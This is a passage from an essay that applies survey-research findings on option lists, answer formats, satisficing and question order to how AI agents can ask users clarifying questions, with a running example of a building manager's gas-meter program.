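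The numbers on a rating scale can change how people interpret its labels. In *Rating Scales*, Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues asked German adults to rate their success in life on eleven points, from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". When the points ran from 0 to 10, 34% chose one between 0 and 5. When they ran from −5 to +5, only 13% chose one in the equivalent range, −5 to 0. Follow-up experiments suggested that people took "not at all successful" to mean a lack of success when it was paired with 0, but outright failure when it was paired with −5.

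The starting amount can also affect answers to questions about money. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, describe a comparison of telephone questions about family income. One version asked whether income was more than $5,000 and worked upwards until the respondent said no. Another started at $25,000 and worked downwards until the respondent said yes. The share reporting $15,000 or more was 37.5% in the first version and 63.7% in the second. An assistant that narrows down a budget this way should expect the same effect.

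Unlike many survey scales, an agent's options may reflect real knowledge of what is normal. If most companies keep meter readings for several years, the manager learns something true and useful from options given in years. But a manager who picks the middle option because it looks normal is mostly repeating the agent's assumption. To find out what the manager needs, the agent could leave a blank for the number, or ask how far back they had to look the last time they disputed a gas bill. The question about the bill, like the program guide, gives them something to remember before they estimate.

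### Answers that are not on the list

In the late 1970s, Schuman and Presser asked Americans what they would most prefer in a job. One group answered in their own words, and the other chose from a card listing five options: high income, no danger of being fired, short hours, chances for advancement, and important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment. Kalton and Schuman report that 59.1% of the people given the card chose accomplishment, while 21.3% of the open answers fitted the nearest category, "stimulating work". For advancement, the figures were 17.2% and 1.8%.

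Nearly 60% of the open answers fitted none of the five options. Many people wanted pleasant work or good working conditions, neither of which was on the card. Yet 99% of the people who saw the card chose an answer from it. Schuman and Presser then rewrote the list to reflect the open answers and repeated the experiment, but even the new list covered only 58% of the open answers.

Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a similar result from a poll after the 2008 US presidential election. Pew asked people which one issue had mattered most to their vote. When interviewers read out five issues, 58% chose the economy, compared with 35% when the question was open. People who heard the list could name something else, but only 8% did, whereas 43% of those asked the open question named an issue that was not among the five. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about four in five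 of the people who would have named an unlisted issue chose a listed one instead.

These results are a reason to be cautious about relying on an "other" box. Schwarz and Hippler report that respondents rarely use one even when it is offered, so an opinion missing from the list is unlikely to appear in the results. Respondents take the list as a sign of what kind of answer the researcher wants, and its items come to mind more readily than anything else. Typing also takes more effort than tapping. Respondents using Barari and colleagues' chatbot likewise accepted categories that didn't fit them and seldom chose "None of the above".

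Users have more at stake than survey respondents, so a manager who knows that the caretaker has only a phone will probably type "phone" if the menu offers just Windows and Mac. A manager with only a vague idea of what they need is less likely to write anything in.

A menu that a model writes itself has a further weakness, because all the options come from the same reading of the request. Suppose the model assumes that someone will type in the gas readings, and offers the building manager three layouts for the entry screen. The building's meter can send its readings automatically, but the manager doesn't know that the program could receive them, so they pick a layout. The menu leaves out the option of having no entry screen, and an "Other" blank below the three layouts does little to suggest it.

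Survey researchers sometimes choose which options to offer by asking an open question in a pilot study and listing the most common answers, as Pew advises. An assistant already has the equivalent of an open answer in the user's own wording of the request, and can check its options against that. If the request gives no hint of its purpose, the assistant should ask one open question about the purpose before offering any options.

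For questions that come up repeatedly, users can help write the list of options. Salganik's *Wiki surveys* describes a project with the New York City Mayor's Office that began with 25 ideas for a greener city. Participants chose the better of two ideas at a time and could add their own, subject to the Office's approval. In about four months, 1,436 people submitted 464 new ideas, and eight of the ten highest-scoring ideas came from participants. The Office would have missed most of the top ten if it had kept to its original list, although this doesn't show that participants' ideas were better on average, since they submitted many more. A developer could similarly review what users type under "Other" and turn frequent answers into options.

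### What people leave out without a list

A closed question can get different answers from an open one without misrepresenting what people think. In another experiment, Schuman and Presser asked what children most need to learn to prepare them for life. Strack and Schwarz report that 61.5% chose "to think for themselves" from a list, but only 4.6% of open answers fitted that category. Many of the people who chose it from the list probably did value it but would not have thought of it on their own.

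Schwarz and Hippler compare an open question to a test of recall and a list to a test of recognition, which people generally find easier. A list also prompts people to mention what they take for granted. Most people asked what they have done today would leave out taking a shower because they assume it is too obvious to be of interest, but they would tick it on a list of activities. Similarly, a manager describing the program they want may never mention that it shouldn't lose their data, but an agent can give them a chance to say so by offering backups as an option.

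Respondents also skip open questions more often than closed ones, both online and by phone, according to Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates*. Schwarz and Hippler add that less educated respondents are especially likely to skip open questions. Relying on open questions would therefore favor users who find it easy to write.

This makes Pew's election result harder to interpret. Some of the people who chose the economy from the list may have recognized the issue that had mattered most to them. Others may have settled for it because their own issue was missing. We can't tell from the percentages how many belonged to each group. Kalton and Schuman report indirect evidence from Schuman and Presser that answers to a well-constructed list are sometimes the more valid ones, but a model can't write such a list if it hasn't understood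 the request.

Even a complete list of options can favor some of them. In January 2002, Pew asked half of a sample whether it was more important for President Bush to focus on domestic or foreign policy, and domestic policy won by 52% to 34%. For the other half, Pew replaced "foreign policy" with "the war on terrorism", and domestic policy lost to this more specific, vivid option by 52% to 33%. So if an agent spells out the consequences of one option, as it should for a user who doesn't know what "production-ready" means, it needs to do so for all of them. Describing one option as "you could lose a year of readings" and the other as "standard setup" largely makes the choice for the user.

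Adding an option can also change how people see the rest. Schwarz and Hippler describe a German survey in which people were more likely to call potatoes and noodles typically German if rice came before them on the list. Similarly, an agent that lists "rebuild the whole system" first may make its other suggestions look modest.

A middle option attracts many people who would otherwise have chosen a side. Kalton and Schuman report that offering one raised the share of neutral answers by 10 to 20 percentage points in one series of experiments and by 15 to 49 in another. Many users will probably pick an option called "balanced", placed between "simple" and "production-ready", even if the agent has only a vague plan for what to build.

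### Ticking boxes or answering yes and no

Some menus let users select several answers. Suppose the agent gives the manager a list of features (backups, error checks, user accounts and monthly charts) and asks them to tick the ones they want, and the manager leaves "backups" blank. In *Comparing Check-All and Forced-Choice Question Formats in Web Surveys*, Smyth, Dillman and colleagues (2006) point out that a blank box can mean that the item doesn't apply, that the respondent is undecided or that they overlooked it. Asking for a yes or no on each feature lets the manager reject backups explicitly.

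Smyth and colleagues compared the two formats 16 times in surveys of students at Washington State University. Students marked an average of 4.1 items per question when they could tick all that applied, and 5.0 when they had to answer yes or no to each. The yes/no format took two and a half times as long on average. Clicking "no" took up some of the extra time, but Smyth and colleagues argue that students also thought harder about each item. On the tick-all lists, students who took longer than average marked 5.6 items and the rest marked 3.7. This is consistent with faster students skimming, although students who ticked more boxes would also need more time.

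A format that gets more ticks is not necessarily more accurate. Pew Research Center's *When Online Survey Respondents Only ‘Select Some That Apply’* describes a 2018 experiment that tested this. Pew asked 4,581 US adults about unpleasant events, such as losing a job and struggling to find another, and randomly gave each person either a select-all list or a yes/no question for each event. People are more likely to conceal such events than to invent them, so Pew treated the higher figure as the more accurate one. All twelve events got more reports in the yes/no format, by an average of 8 percentage points. For example, 52% reported being overcharged by a mechanic or home repairman in the yes/no format, compared with 36% in the select-all format. The ranking of the events hardly changed. Pew now uses the yes/no format in its online surveys whenever possible.

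MeasuringU, a firm that studies user experience, considers such a policy premature for its own field. Its *Comparing Select-All-That-Apply with Two Yes/No Item Formats* lists gaps between the formats ranging from under 1% to 24%. One of the small figures, 0.8% for Smyth and colleagues' study, looks too low. The students had an average of 12.5 items to choose from, so 0.9 extra ticks is a gap of about 7 percentage points, close to Pew's. But MeasuringU's own two surveys found gaps of only 0.05% and 3.1%, so the yes/no format doesn't always make much difference.

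A bigger problem for assistants is that Pew's test of accuracy works only for things people would rather not report. In an earlier Pew experiment on personal traits, 78% agreed in the yes/no format that honor and duty were their core values, but only 44% ticked that statement on a list. The experiment doesn't show which figure is closer to the truth. The yes/no figure may include people who tend to say yes to anything. Smyth and colleagues checked for this on two questions by adding a neutral or "don't know" option, and found that this did not reduce the "yes" answers.

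That is reassuring when students describe their campus and the sports they follow, but wishes are different because agreeing to another feature seems to have no downside. A manager asked separately about backups, error checks, user accounts and charts may well say yes to all four, and end up with a program that is harder to use than the one they needed. The agent can make a "no" more likely where it is the right answer by stating the downside of each feature, such as "User accounts: the caretaker will need a password."

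*Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023), which Eckman and colleagues cite to support their argument, reports an experiment that made the same comparison with labelers. In late 2022, 917 people, each using one of five screen layouts, judged whether 3,000 tweets contained offensive language or hate speech.

| Layout | Labeled offensive | Labeled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| One screen per tweet, tick all that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% |
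| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The single screen produced the fewest labels for both hate speech and offensive language, as the survey results would predict. Kern and colleagues then trained separate copies of BERT, an early language model, on the labels from each layout. They scored the models by balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of positive and negative cases a model gets right. For offensive language, the models trained on single-screen labels did worst, scoring 0.772 compared with 0.792 to 0.802 for the other layouts. For hate speech, they scored 0.690, within the others' range of 0.681 to 0.704, and they came first on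 another common measure.

Kern and colleagues had no set of correct labels to test the models against, so they used the labelers' own answers, four-fifths of which came from the layouts that separated the questions. This could have favored the models trained on those layouts. It doesn't explain the result for offensive language, though, because the single-screen models did worst on every test set for that task, including the one from their own layout. The experiment is good evidence that layout changes labels, but weaker evidence that separate questions produce better ones.

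### Examples, filled-in answers and recommendations

Examples in a question work like a short, unofficial list of options. Eckman and colleagues cite Tourangeau and colleagues (2014), who found that examples help when they remind respondents of things they would have forgotten or weren't sure they should include. But if all the examples are common, respondents tend to leave out less common things. If the agent asks what the program should warn about, "for example, a missing reading", the manager may think of mistyped numbers but not of a sudden jump in gas use that could mean a leak. The jump would be a better example, since the manager is likely to think of missing readings anyway.

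An answer that is already filled in influences people more than an example does. Eckman and colleagues also describe research by Jäckle and Eckman (2019) on surveys that interview the same people repeatedly. When respondents hear what they said last time, they tend to report that it still applies, so they leave wrong entries in place and don't add missing ones. Suggested answers have a similar effect on labelers, who work faster with them but may trust them too much and fail to correct mistakes.

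This is a problem for the shopping forms that Ptacek counted, most of which arrived with every answer already selected. A buyer who leaves "roads and pavements" selected may run on roads, may not care or may not have looked. A blank box on a tick-all list is ambiguous in the same way, but here the assistant has what looks like a positive answer. An assistant that keeps paradata could at least rely less on the answers a user left alone than on those they changed or tapped.

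Remembered preferences are the closest parallel to Jäckle and Eckman's surveys. If the manager's last report was for the board, the assistant may ask, "For the board again?" Survey experience suggests that the manager will say yes too often, including when this report is for the engineers. Because a report's readers can change with every request, the assistant could instead ask who will read it and mention the board only if the answer is unclear. Asking this way would be tiresome for things that rarely change, such as whether the manager uses metric units, so the assistant can reuse what it knows about those and show that it has done so.

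Users infer more from a "recommended" label, like the one in Google's Antigravity, than from an option's place on the list. By Grice's maxims, a cooperative speaker who recommends something has a reason for it, so a user will suppose that the agent has looked at the files and knows something they don't. This is often true when the user is choosing a database, and most users would be worse off without the advice. But the agent knows less than the manager does about who will enter the gas readings, so its recommendation there is only a guess.

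Agents should therefore add recommendations only to questions about how to do something, not to questions about what the user wants or what their circumstances are. Some questions mix the two. In AndyAWD's example, the agent recommended overwriting the user's settings file. The agent may be right that this is the cleanest way to install the new settings, but only the user knows whether the old ones matter. A short reason would help here. From "Recommended: avoids conflicts with your old settings", the user can see that the agent considered conflicts but not whether they still need the old file.

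Developers can test how much labels that recommend an option influence users by omitting them at random. A large difference in users' choices wouldn't prove that the label does harm, since following good advice is sensible. It would be stronger evidence of harm if users who saw the label later reversed their choices more often.

### Choosing a format

No single format suits everything the agent needs to ask about the gas-meter program.

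| What the agent needs to know | Suitable format | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| What the readings are for | Open question | The agent can't yet write a complete list |
| How many years of readings the manager uses | Blank for a number, after a reminder of a past occasion | A range would suggest what is normal |
| Which devices the caretaker has | Tick-all list with a write-in field | The likely answers are few, familiar and easy to recognize |
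| Which features to include | Yes or no for each, with its cost | A blank box is ambiguous, and a free "yes" is too easy |
| Where to store the data | Short list with a recommendation and a reason | The agent knows more about this than the manager |

Question order matters too, because an open question works best before the user has seen any options. Pew has found that people who answer closed questions on a topic are much more likely to mention the ideas in them when an open question follows. If the manager has just chosen between three entry screens and is then asked what the readings are for, they will probably talk about typing them in.

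## Answers given with little effort

A clear question with good options does little for a manager who doesn't read it. Suppose the coding agent asks whether to store the gas readings in a spreadsheet, in a database on the building's server or with an online service. The manager wants to see the program running before going home, so they glance at the menu and tap "spreadsheet", the first option.

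Survey researchers took the term "satisficing" from Herbert Simon, who used it to mean settling for a good-enough solution instead of looking for the best one. Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *Satisficing*, applied the idea to surveys, which take a lot of mental effort and offer little in return. Respondents may start out wanting to help or to express themselves, but Krosnick and Alwin suspected that many no longer feel either desire a short way into the interview.

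### Weak and strong satisficing

Jon Krosnick set out the full theory of satisficing in 1991. In weak satisficing, people go through all four steps of answering, but hastily. They take the first option that seems acceptable, or agree with whatever the question asserts. In strong satisficing, they skip one or more steps, typically retrieval and judgment, and pick an answer some other way. They may give everything the same rating, favor keeping things as they are, say "don't know" or choose at random.

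Krosnick named three causes: a difficult task, low ability and low motivation. Roberts, in *Satisficing in Surveys*, gives the relation he proposed between them, where the *a*'s are weights:

p(satisficing) = a₁(task difficulty) / [a₂(ability) × a₃(motivation)]

This equation is only a rough sketch. Its right-hand side can exceed 1, which a probability can't, and its three weights merge into a single constant, so nobody could estimate them separately. But researchers can test whether the causes multiply. If so, halving someone's motivation doubles the probability, for example from 0.1 to 0.2 on an easy question and from 0.4 to 0.8 on a hard one. A tired person should therefore answer easy questions almost as well as a rested person, but hard questions much worse.

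The manager knows the building well but little about databases. By this account, a manager in a hurry would still answer "Who will enter the readings?" properly, but would be more likely to tap an arbitrary option when asked about storage.

### First on a screen, last over the phone

People who stop at the first acceptable option will give different answers if the options change places. Survey researchers call this an option-order effect. People who read the list tend to favor early options, while people who hear it tend to favor later ones. Readers usually start at the top and tend to look for reasons to accept an option, and by the time they reach the later ones, their minds are occupied with the earlier ones. Listeners can't dwell on the first option because the interviewer is already reading out the second. They get a pause to think only after the last option, which is also the freshest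 in memory.

In 1984 the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, tested whether the order of a printed list affected people's answers. Respondents saw a card with 13 qualities and chose the three most desirable in a child. About two-thirds saw the card in its usual order and the rest saw it in reverse. "Good manners" was chosen by 26.4% of people when it came first and 10.1% when it came last. The share choosing "considerate of others" rose from 24.9% to 39.5% when it moved from eleventh place to third. The effects were generally larger among people with less schooling and smaller vocabularies. When the same people then named the three least desirable qualities, the order made almost no difference, perhaps because they now knew the list.

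*Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* (Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues, 2007) provides the largest collection of evidence on lists read aloud. It pools 548 experiments from Gallup telephone polls between 1995 and 2000. In each experiment, a random half of the sample heard a question's two options in reverse order. On average, an option gained 2.19 percentage points from coming last instead of first. The shift towards the last option was statistically significant in 19.2% of the experiments. Only 1.8% had a significant shift towards the first option, no more than chance would produce.

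Suppose a fraction *s* of respondents always take the last option and everyone else ignores the order. Moving an option from first to last then raises its share by exactly *s*. So the Gallup result of 2.19 points is what we would see if about one respondent in 46 always took the last option. The true number could be higher, because anyone who always took the first option would cancel out someone who always took the last.

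The shift was bigger when the question was hard to understand, and about 1.9 points bigger when the options were full sentences instead of single words. It is still better to replace a label such as "simple" with a description of what the user will get, because a misread label can do much more damage than a shift of that size. But the descriptions should be short to limit the shift.

In longer interviews, the shift also grew with the number of questions already asked, but Holbrook and colleagues found no such relation among the experiments with 20 or fewer earlier questions. An agent that asks three or four questions is therefore unlikely to tire people in this way, though it could still annoy them by interrupting.

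Some of the Gallup questions sounded complete before the interviewer had read any options, as in "How do you feel about President Bill Clinton? Is he trustworthy or dangerous?" The shift was 1.54 points smaller for these questions than for those that began "Which of the following". Holbrook and colleagues think some people used the brief pause after the opening sentence to form an answer of their own. They caution that these people may have thought no harder than anyone else and just focused on a different option.

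People should therefore be more likely to choose the first option in a text menu and the last option a voice assistant reads out, but neither set of numbers applies directly. People read an assistant's text menu, as they read the card, but it usually has only a few options, like the Gallup questions. In Antigravity, the agent can put its recommended option first. Both the position and the recommendation then make users more likely to choose that option, and a developer can't separate the two effects without varying one of them.

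Holbrook and colleagues advise survey organizations to rotate the order of options routinely. Across a thousand respondents, rotation cancels the bias. For a single user, it only turns the bias into a random error. The hurried manager still taps the top option and gets whichever kind of storage is listed there. Rotation still lets developers measure how often users choose by position.

### Agreeing, rating everything alike and dodging follow-ups

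Researchers can detect acquiescence by giving a statement to one half of a sample and its opposite to the other half. If the percentages who agree in each half add up to more than 100%, some people would have agreed with either statement. According to Krosnick, a hurried respondent thinks of one reason the statement might be true and stops there.

Other explanations do not involve haste. Krosnick and Alwin acknowledge that respondents may be giving the answer a question seems to call for, or trying to impress the interviewer. Roberts points out that people and cultures probably differ in how readily they agree. Grice's maxims also suggest that if the agent writes "I assume this report is for the board. Correct?", a careful manager may say yes because they suppose the agent found this in the files. Slowing that manager down would not help, but an open question avoids the problem whichever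 explanation is right.

Giving every item the same rating is called non-differentiation, or straightlining when the answers run down one column of a grid. In the 1980 General Social Survey, about 470 people rated the same 13 qualities of a child from "extremely important" to "not important at all". Krosnick and Alwin found that almost 10% gave all 13 the same rating, and another 10.9% did so for all but one or two. People with more education varied their ratings more (a correlation of .25).

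These ratings would have changed what researchers concluded about parents. Earlier studies, which had people rank the qualities, found that those who valued self-direction tended not to value conformity. In the ratings this opposition nearly disappeared, with a correlation of −.12. It strengthened to as much as −.47 as Krosnick and Alwin removed more of the people who rated everything alike. Part of that change comes from the method, though, because selecting people who rate the qualities differently tends to produce more opposition between the qualities.

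A manager who would say yes to every feature of the program can just as easily rate them all "very important". Asking for the two that matter most would force a choice, but identical answers can be honest, and a manager who values all the features equally would have to choose too. *Straightlining prevalence across domains of social media use*, a paper on giving identical answers, notes that some similarity is valid when the questions concern related things.

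Only one of the 141 studies that Roberts reviewed tested whether low effort leads people to endorse the status quo. Agents often offer an option such as "keep the current layout", so the question matters more for them than it has for surveys.

Motivated misreporting is giving a false answer to avoid follow-up questions. Suppose a survey asks whether the respondent has bought a coat this year, and a yes leads to questions about the price, the shop and the month. It then does the same for shoes and shirts. Respondents soon learn that "no" saves time. Researchers have detected this by showing that more people say yes when all the yes/no questions come before any of the follow-ups. Someone who misreports this way may know the right answer, so a clearer question won't help.

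An agent can also teach its users that answering yes leads to more questions. If a user says yes to backups and then gets three questions about how often and where, they may say no to user accounts just to avoid more follow-ups. The agent can reduce this problem by asking all the feature questions on one screen before it asks for any details. This will probably work less well for someone who uses the agent every day and knows the follow-ups are coming.

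### How well the theory predicts

Roberts reviewed studies published between 1987 and 2015 and compared their results with Krosnick's predictions. Some studies count in both columns on the right.

| Behavior | Studies | At least one effect as predicted | At least one opposite effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option-order effects | 33 | 22 | 6 |
| Answering "don't know" | 38 | 24 | 8 |
| Choosing a middle option | 25 | 9 | 2 |
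| Agreeing with statements | 24 | 8 | 6 |
| Giving identical ratings | 37 | 15 | 12 |

The theory predicts the effects of option order well, but it is much less accurate about agreement and identical ratings, where the opposite result was almost as common as the predicted one. Of the three causes, task difficulty had the most consistent effect, with 58 of the 78 studies that examined it finding one, compared with 39 of 57 for motivation and 39 of 64 for ability. Journals tend to favor positive results, so these proportions are probably too high.

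Support for the multiplication in Krosnick's formula is weaker. Of the 64 studies that could have tested whether the causes strengthen one another, half reported such an effect. The Gallup experiments are among the better evidence. In these, Holbrook and colleagues scored each question's difficulty from 0 to 1 and estimated how much it increased the shift towards the last option. The estimate was 28.05 for people who had not finished high school, 21.34 for those who had, and 0.95 for those with at least some college. As the formula implies, difficult wording barely affected the people best able to cope with it.

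The results on age fit this explanation poorly. Working memory declines in old age, so older people should be more prone to order effects, but in the Gallup data the average shift was 2.07 points for people aged 65 and over and 2.21 for everyone else. An earlier analysis had found a difference by age, but Holbrook and colleagues suspect that it reflected education, because older Americans in the 1970s had spent less time in school than younger ones.

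Krosnick and Alwin also expected parents to answer questions about children more carefully than other people, but parents did not. This is only one result, and being a parent is a crude measure of motivation. Still, it is a reason not to assume that people think hard about a question because its subject matters to them.

Roberts's more basic complaint is that researchers who use the theory rarely measure effort directly. They infer satisficing from an order effect, and when the predicted pattern doesn't appear, they tend to conclude that nobody was satisficing instead of questioning the theory. A developer could make the same mistake by treating every tap on a first option as careless, since a manager who taps "spreadsheet" when it is listed first may want a spreadsheet.

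### Detecting careless answers

Response time is the easiest form of paradata to collect. *Reducing speeding in web surveys by providing immediate feedback* (Conrad, Tourangeau and colleagues, 2017) reports six web experiments that flagged anyone who answered in less than 350 milliseconds per word of the question, or 3.5 seconds for a ten-word question. Across the experiments, between 37% and 85% of respondents who received no warnings were that fast on at least one of seven questions.

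Other respondents, chosen at random, saw a message when they answered too quickly, with a note that they seemed to have responded very quickly, a request to give the question enough thought and an offer to go back. They slowed down on later questions in all six experiments. This held whether the message appeared only the first time or every time, and it still worked when the same people took another survey a month later. The number who gave up did not rise noticeably.

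There is less evidence that people also answered better. In the one experiment where answers could be checked, which used simple arithmetic, the message improved accuracy for one important subgroup. In another, it reduced straightlining later in the survey. Conrad and colleagues also asked people at the start to commit to reading each question carefully, which added to the benefit of the messages on several measures.

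Some fast answers are good. Conrad and colleagues cite a median reading speed of about 215 milliseconds per word for American college students. At that speed, a student reads a ten-word question in a little over two seconds and has 1.35 seconds left before the system flags the answer as too fast, which is enough time for someone who already knows it. Zhang and Conrad describe research in which people who kept their opinion after hearing a counterargument had answered faster than those who changed it, which suggests that quick answers can come from settled views.

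People who answer the same questions repeatedly have even more reason to be quick. *Burden and Inattentive Responding in a 12-Month Intensive Longitudinal Study* reports interviews with young adults whose phones repeatedly prompted them to take short surveys. One 26-year-old rushed to "get it done with so it wouldn't annoy me again". Another participant would hear the notification and think through the past hour before opening the survey, so the answers were ready. Response times alone would not distinguish these two people. Similarly, a manager who quickly confirms metric units for the fifth time may be rushing or may already know the answer.

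*Response heaping in interviewer-administered surveys* (2014) found that rounding answers to numbers such as 50 or 100 may sometimes come from more thought and produce better data, though researchers often take it as a sign of low effort.

Researchers can detect carelessness more directly with attention checks. They include an item such as "Answer with 'Disagree' for this item" and treat anyone who doesn't do so as careless. Goldammer, Stöckli and colleagues (2024), in *Careless responding detection revisited*, tested eight such items in an experiment that manipulated whether people responded carelessly. When the cutoff was set to wrongly flag only 1% of careful respondents, the checks caught 58% of those who were careless throughout and 35% of those who were careless for part of the questionnaire. With a cutoff that wrongly flagged 5%, they caught 69% and 54%.

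Even if the checks wrongly flag only 5% of careful respondents, a large share of the flags can be false. If 100 of 1,000 respondents are careless for part of a questionnaire, the checks would catch 54 of them and wrongly flag 45 of the 900 careful ones, so nearly half the flags would be false.

Goldammer and colleagues also tested 14 measures that respondents don't notice. The best were based on contradictions, such as different answers to questions with nearly the same meaning. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the effective measures combined detected every fully careless respondent but only 38% of the partly careless ones. Average response time was good for detecting people who were careless throughout, but much weaker for those who were careless only part of the time. Runs of identical answers were among the least useful signs, possibly because they are so obvious that people trying to escape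 detection avoid them.

These methods suit a questionnaire with dozens of items. An agent that has asked one question has no other answers to compare, so it can use only response time and perhaps a record of changed selections. An attention check would be out of place in a menu. Goldammer and colleagues note that such items can confuse careful respondents and make them less willing to cooperate, and a manager told to tap "database" to prove that they are reading could reasonably switch to another agent.

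### Tapping the first option to get on with the task

The manager has to live with the program, so they should be more careful than a survey respondent, just as the people looking up a rent checked definitions more often. But reading the menu delays them immediately, while any trouble from a bad choice comes later. They may easily be too impatient to read it, especially when the question interrupts something they were keen to see finished.

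Asking during the activity may not be bad in itself. *The benefits of in situ reporting* compares short surveys that public transit riders answered during a trip with ones they answered soon afterwards. Riders rushed 39.8% of the surveys during trips and 47.3% of the later ones. The difference became only marginally significant once the researchers allowed for how many surveys each person had already done, since practice made people faster. However, this result may not apply to the manager, who is trying to leave, because riders have time to fill during a trip.

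Satisficing can also be the right decision for a user. If all three kinds of storage would do, comparing them wastes the manager's time, and settling for what Simon called a good-enough solution is sensible. A survey researcher loses information when a respondent does this, but an agent loses very little if it knows the manager doesn't mind. The agent makes a mistake when it treats an indifferent tap as a firm preference and, for example, refuses to suggest a database six months later because the manager "chose" a spreadsheet.

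A "you decide" option would let users openly leave the choice to the agent, as does the skip button in Google's AI Mode and Gemini CLI. When the manager skips a question, it is clear that the agent has no answer, whereas a careless tap looks the same as a considered one. But the manager might also choose "you decide" to save effort, even on questions about the building that only the manager can answer. An agent could reasonably offer the option when asking about storage and leave it out when asking who will enter the readings.

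Careless answers do less damage in large surveys. Vriesema and Gehlbach (2019), in *Assessing survey satisficing*, found that satisficing was common among 409,721 American schoolchildren but affected data quality less than they had expected. An agent acting on one hurried tap has no other answers to offset a careless one.

Because hurried users tend to tap the first option in a text menu, the agent should put an option there that does little harm if chosen by mistake. In the Antigravity example, if the agent had listed "keep my current settings" first instead of recommending an overwrite, a hurried user would still have the file and could replace it later. If the user does choose to overwrite it, a second message is worth the delay because it gives even a careful reader a last chance to notice a mistake. The message should state the consequence: "This deletes your current settings." It shouldn't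 tell users that they answered too quickly, which would insult those who had read the question.

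## How earlier questions change later answers

A careful manager who reads every option may still answer differently depending on what the agent asked before. Suppose a building has a heating contractor and an electrical contractor. The agent asks whether the heating contractor may download the gas readings, and the manager says yes because that contractor uses them to adjust the boilers. The agent then asks the same about the electrical contractor, who has no use for them. The manager would probably say no if asked only this question, but may say yes straight after the first one because it seems unfair to refuse one firm what the other is getting.

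Survey researchers call this a question-order effect. They have found several possible causes, and the remedy depends on which one applies.

### Four ways one answer can affect the next

Assimilation pulls a later answer towards an earlier one. In September 1997, Gallup asked 1,002 Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. Half heard Clinton's name first and half heard Gore's. Wang and Busemeyer (2013), in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*, report that 50% said yes about Clinton when he came first and 57% when he came after Gore. For Gore, 68% said yes when he came first and 60% when he came after Clinton. The usual explanation is that people saw the president and vice president as similar, so their view of one influenced their view of the other.

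Contrast makes the answers to two related questions differ more. In March 1995, Gallup asked whether two leading Republicans, Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole, were honest. Among people who gave a definite answer, 48% called Gingrich honest when he came first, but only 41% did when he came after the better-regarded Dole. Dole's rating was less than three points higher when he came after Gingrich, a difference that could easily be chance. Similarly, someone rating an assistant's responses one after another might mark down an average response because it follows an excellent one.

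It is hard to predict which of the two will occur. Gingrich and Dole belonged to the same party, so assimilation would have been a reasonable guess for them too. In *Thoughts on the Nature of Context Effects*, a review of decades of such experiments, Smith complains that researchers kept collecting examples without testing rival explanations.

The manager with two contractors is following a norm of even-handedness, which holds that both sides should get the same treatment. *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures* (Stark, Silber and colleagues, 2018) reports a 1948 experiment in which 37% of Americans said that the United States should admit Communist reporters. In another group, who were first asked whether a Communist country such as Russia should admit American reporters, 73% agreed to admit Communist ones. The second group's answers are not obviously worse, since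 the first question may have reminded people of a principle they sincerely held. But the manager's two contractors have different needs, and an agent could avoid this effect by asking what each of them uses the readings for.

Subtraction means leaving out of a general answer whatever a specific question has already covered. The best-known possible example is a 1979 experiment on abortion. When the general question came first, 60.7% of Americans said that a married woman who wants no more children should be able to get a legal abortion, but only 48.1% said so after a question about a likely serious defect in the baby. Support for legal abortion in the case of a defect was about the same in either order (84.0% and 83.0%). Grice's maxims imply that a speaker won't ask for the same information twice, so people who heard the general question second may have taken it to be about women with no such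 medical reason.

Two findings give good reason to doubt this explanation. When Bishop and colleagues asked people why they favored or opposed abortion for the married woman, nobody mentioned birth defects. Smith found that the drop was about as large among people who opposed abortion even for a birth defect (12.8 points) as among those who accepted it (13.1 points), although the opponents had no accepted reason to subtract. The 12.8-point figure is imprecise because it comes from only 99 people. The main alternative explanation is contrast, in which not wanting more children may seem a weaker reason next to a serious defect.

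Subtraction is easier to imagine when one question asks about a whole and the other about a part. *Contrast effects and subtraction in part-whole questions* describes a telephone experiment with 913 adults in Oregon and 786 in Idaho, whose answers about their state's economy changed after a similar question about the local economy. An agent could cause the same problem by asking detailed questions about charts and then "What matters most to you in this program?" The manager may leave out the charts because they have just discussed them, and the agent may conclude that the charts are unimportant. The agent can prevent this by adding "including the charts" to the general question or by asking that question first.

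### Repeating the experiments in 12 countries

Most of the classic experiments used American respondents. Between 2013 and 2015, Stark and colleagues repeated two of them, the abortion experiment and a 1947 test of even-handedness, with 25,640 people in 12 countries. The even-handedness test asked whether labor unions and businesses should be allowed to spend money on elections. In the original 1947 experiment, support for business spending rose from 13.3% to 23.6% when the question about unions came first, and support for union spending fell from 23.2% to 16.3% when the question about businesses came first.

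Stark and colleagues reasoned that the norm can change answers only where people already favor one side. They found such a preference in seven of the 11 samples that received these questions. In all of the seven except Iceland, support for the less popular side rose when its question came after the one about the more popular side. People favored unions in the United States, Canada, the Netherlands and Britain, and businesses in Denmark and Taiwan. In the four samples without a clear preference, order made no significant difference. These null results are good evidence for the explanation because they occurred where the explanation implies there should be no effect. But support for the more popular side fell only in the United States and Canada, so the 1947 result replicated mainly for the less popular side.

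The abortion effect was more widespread and harder to explain. It appeared in ten of the 11 samples where people considered a birth defect the better reason, though only marginally in one of the two American samples. It did not appear in Japan. It also appeared in Denmark, Norway and Sweden, where people had accepted both reasons equally often, which neither subtraction nor contrast predicts. Stark and colleagues suggest that a yes/no question may have been too coarse to show that Scandinavians also saw one reason as stronger. Similarly, someone asked whether two stones are "light" or "heavy" may call both heavy even though one weighs far more.

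Education made no consistent difference to either effect, whereas option-order effects tend to be stronger among people with less schooling. An older meta-analysis found stronger even-handedness effects among less educated people, so the matter isn't settled. Still, the new data give little reason to think that question-order effects come mainly from careless answering, so an agent can't count on avoiding them by getting the manager to slow down.

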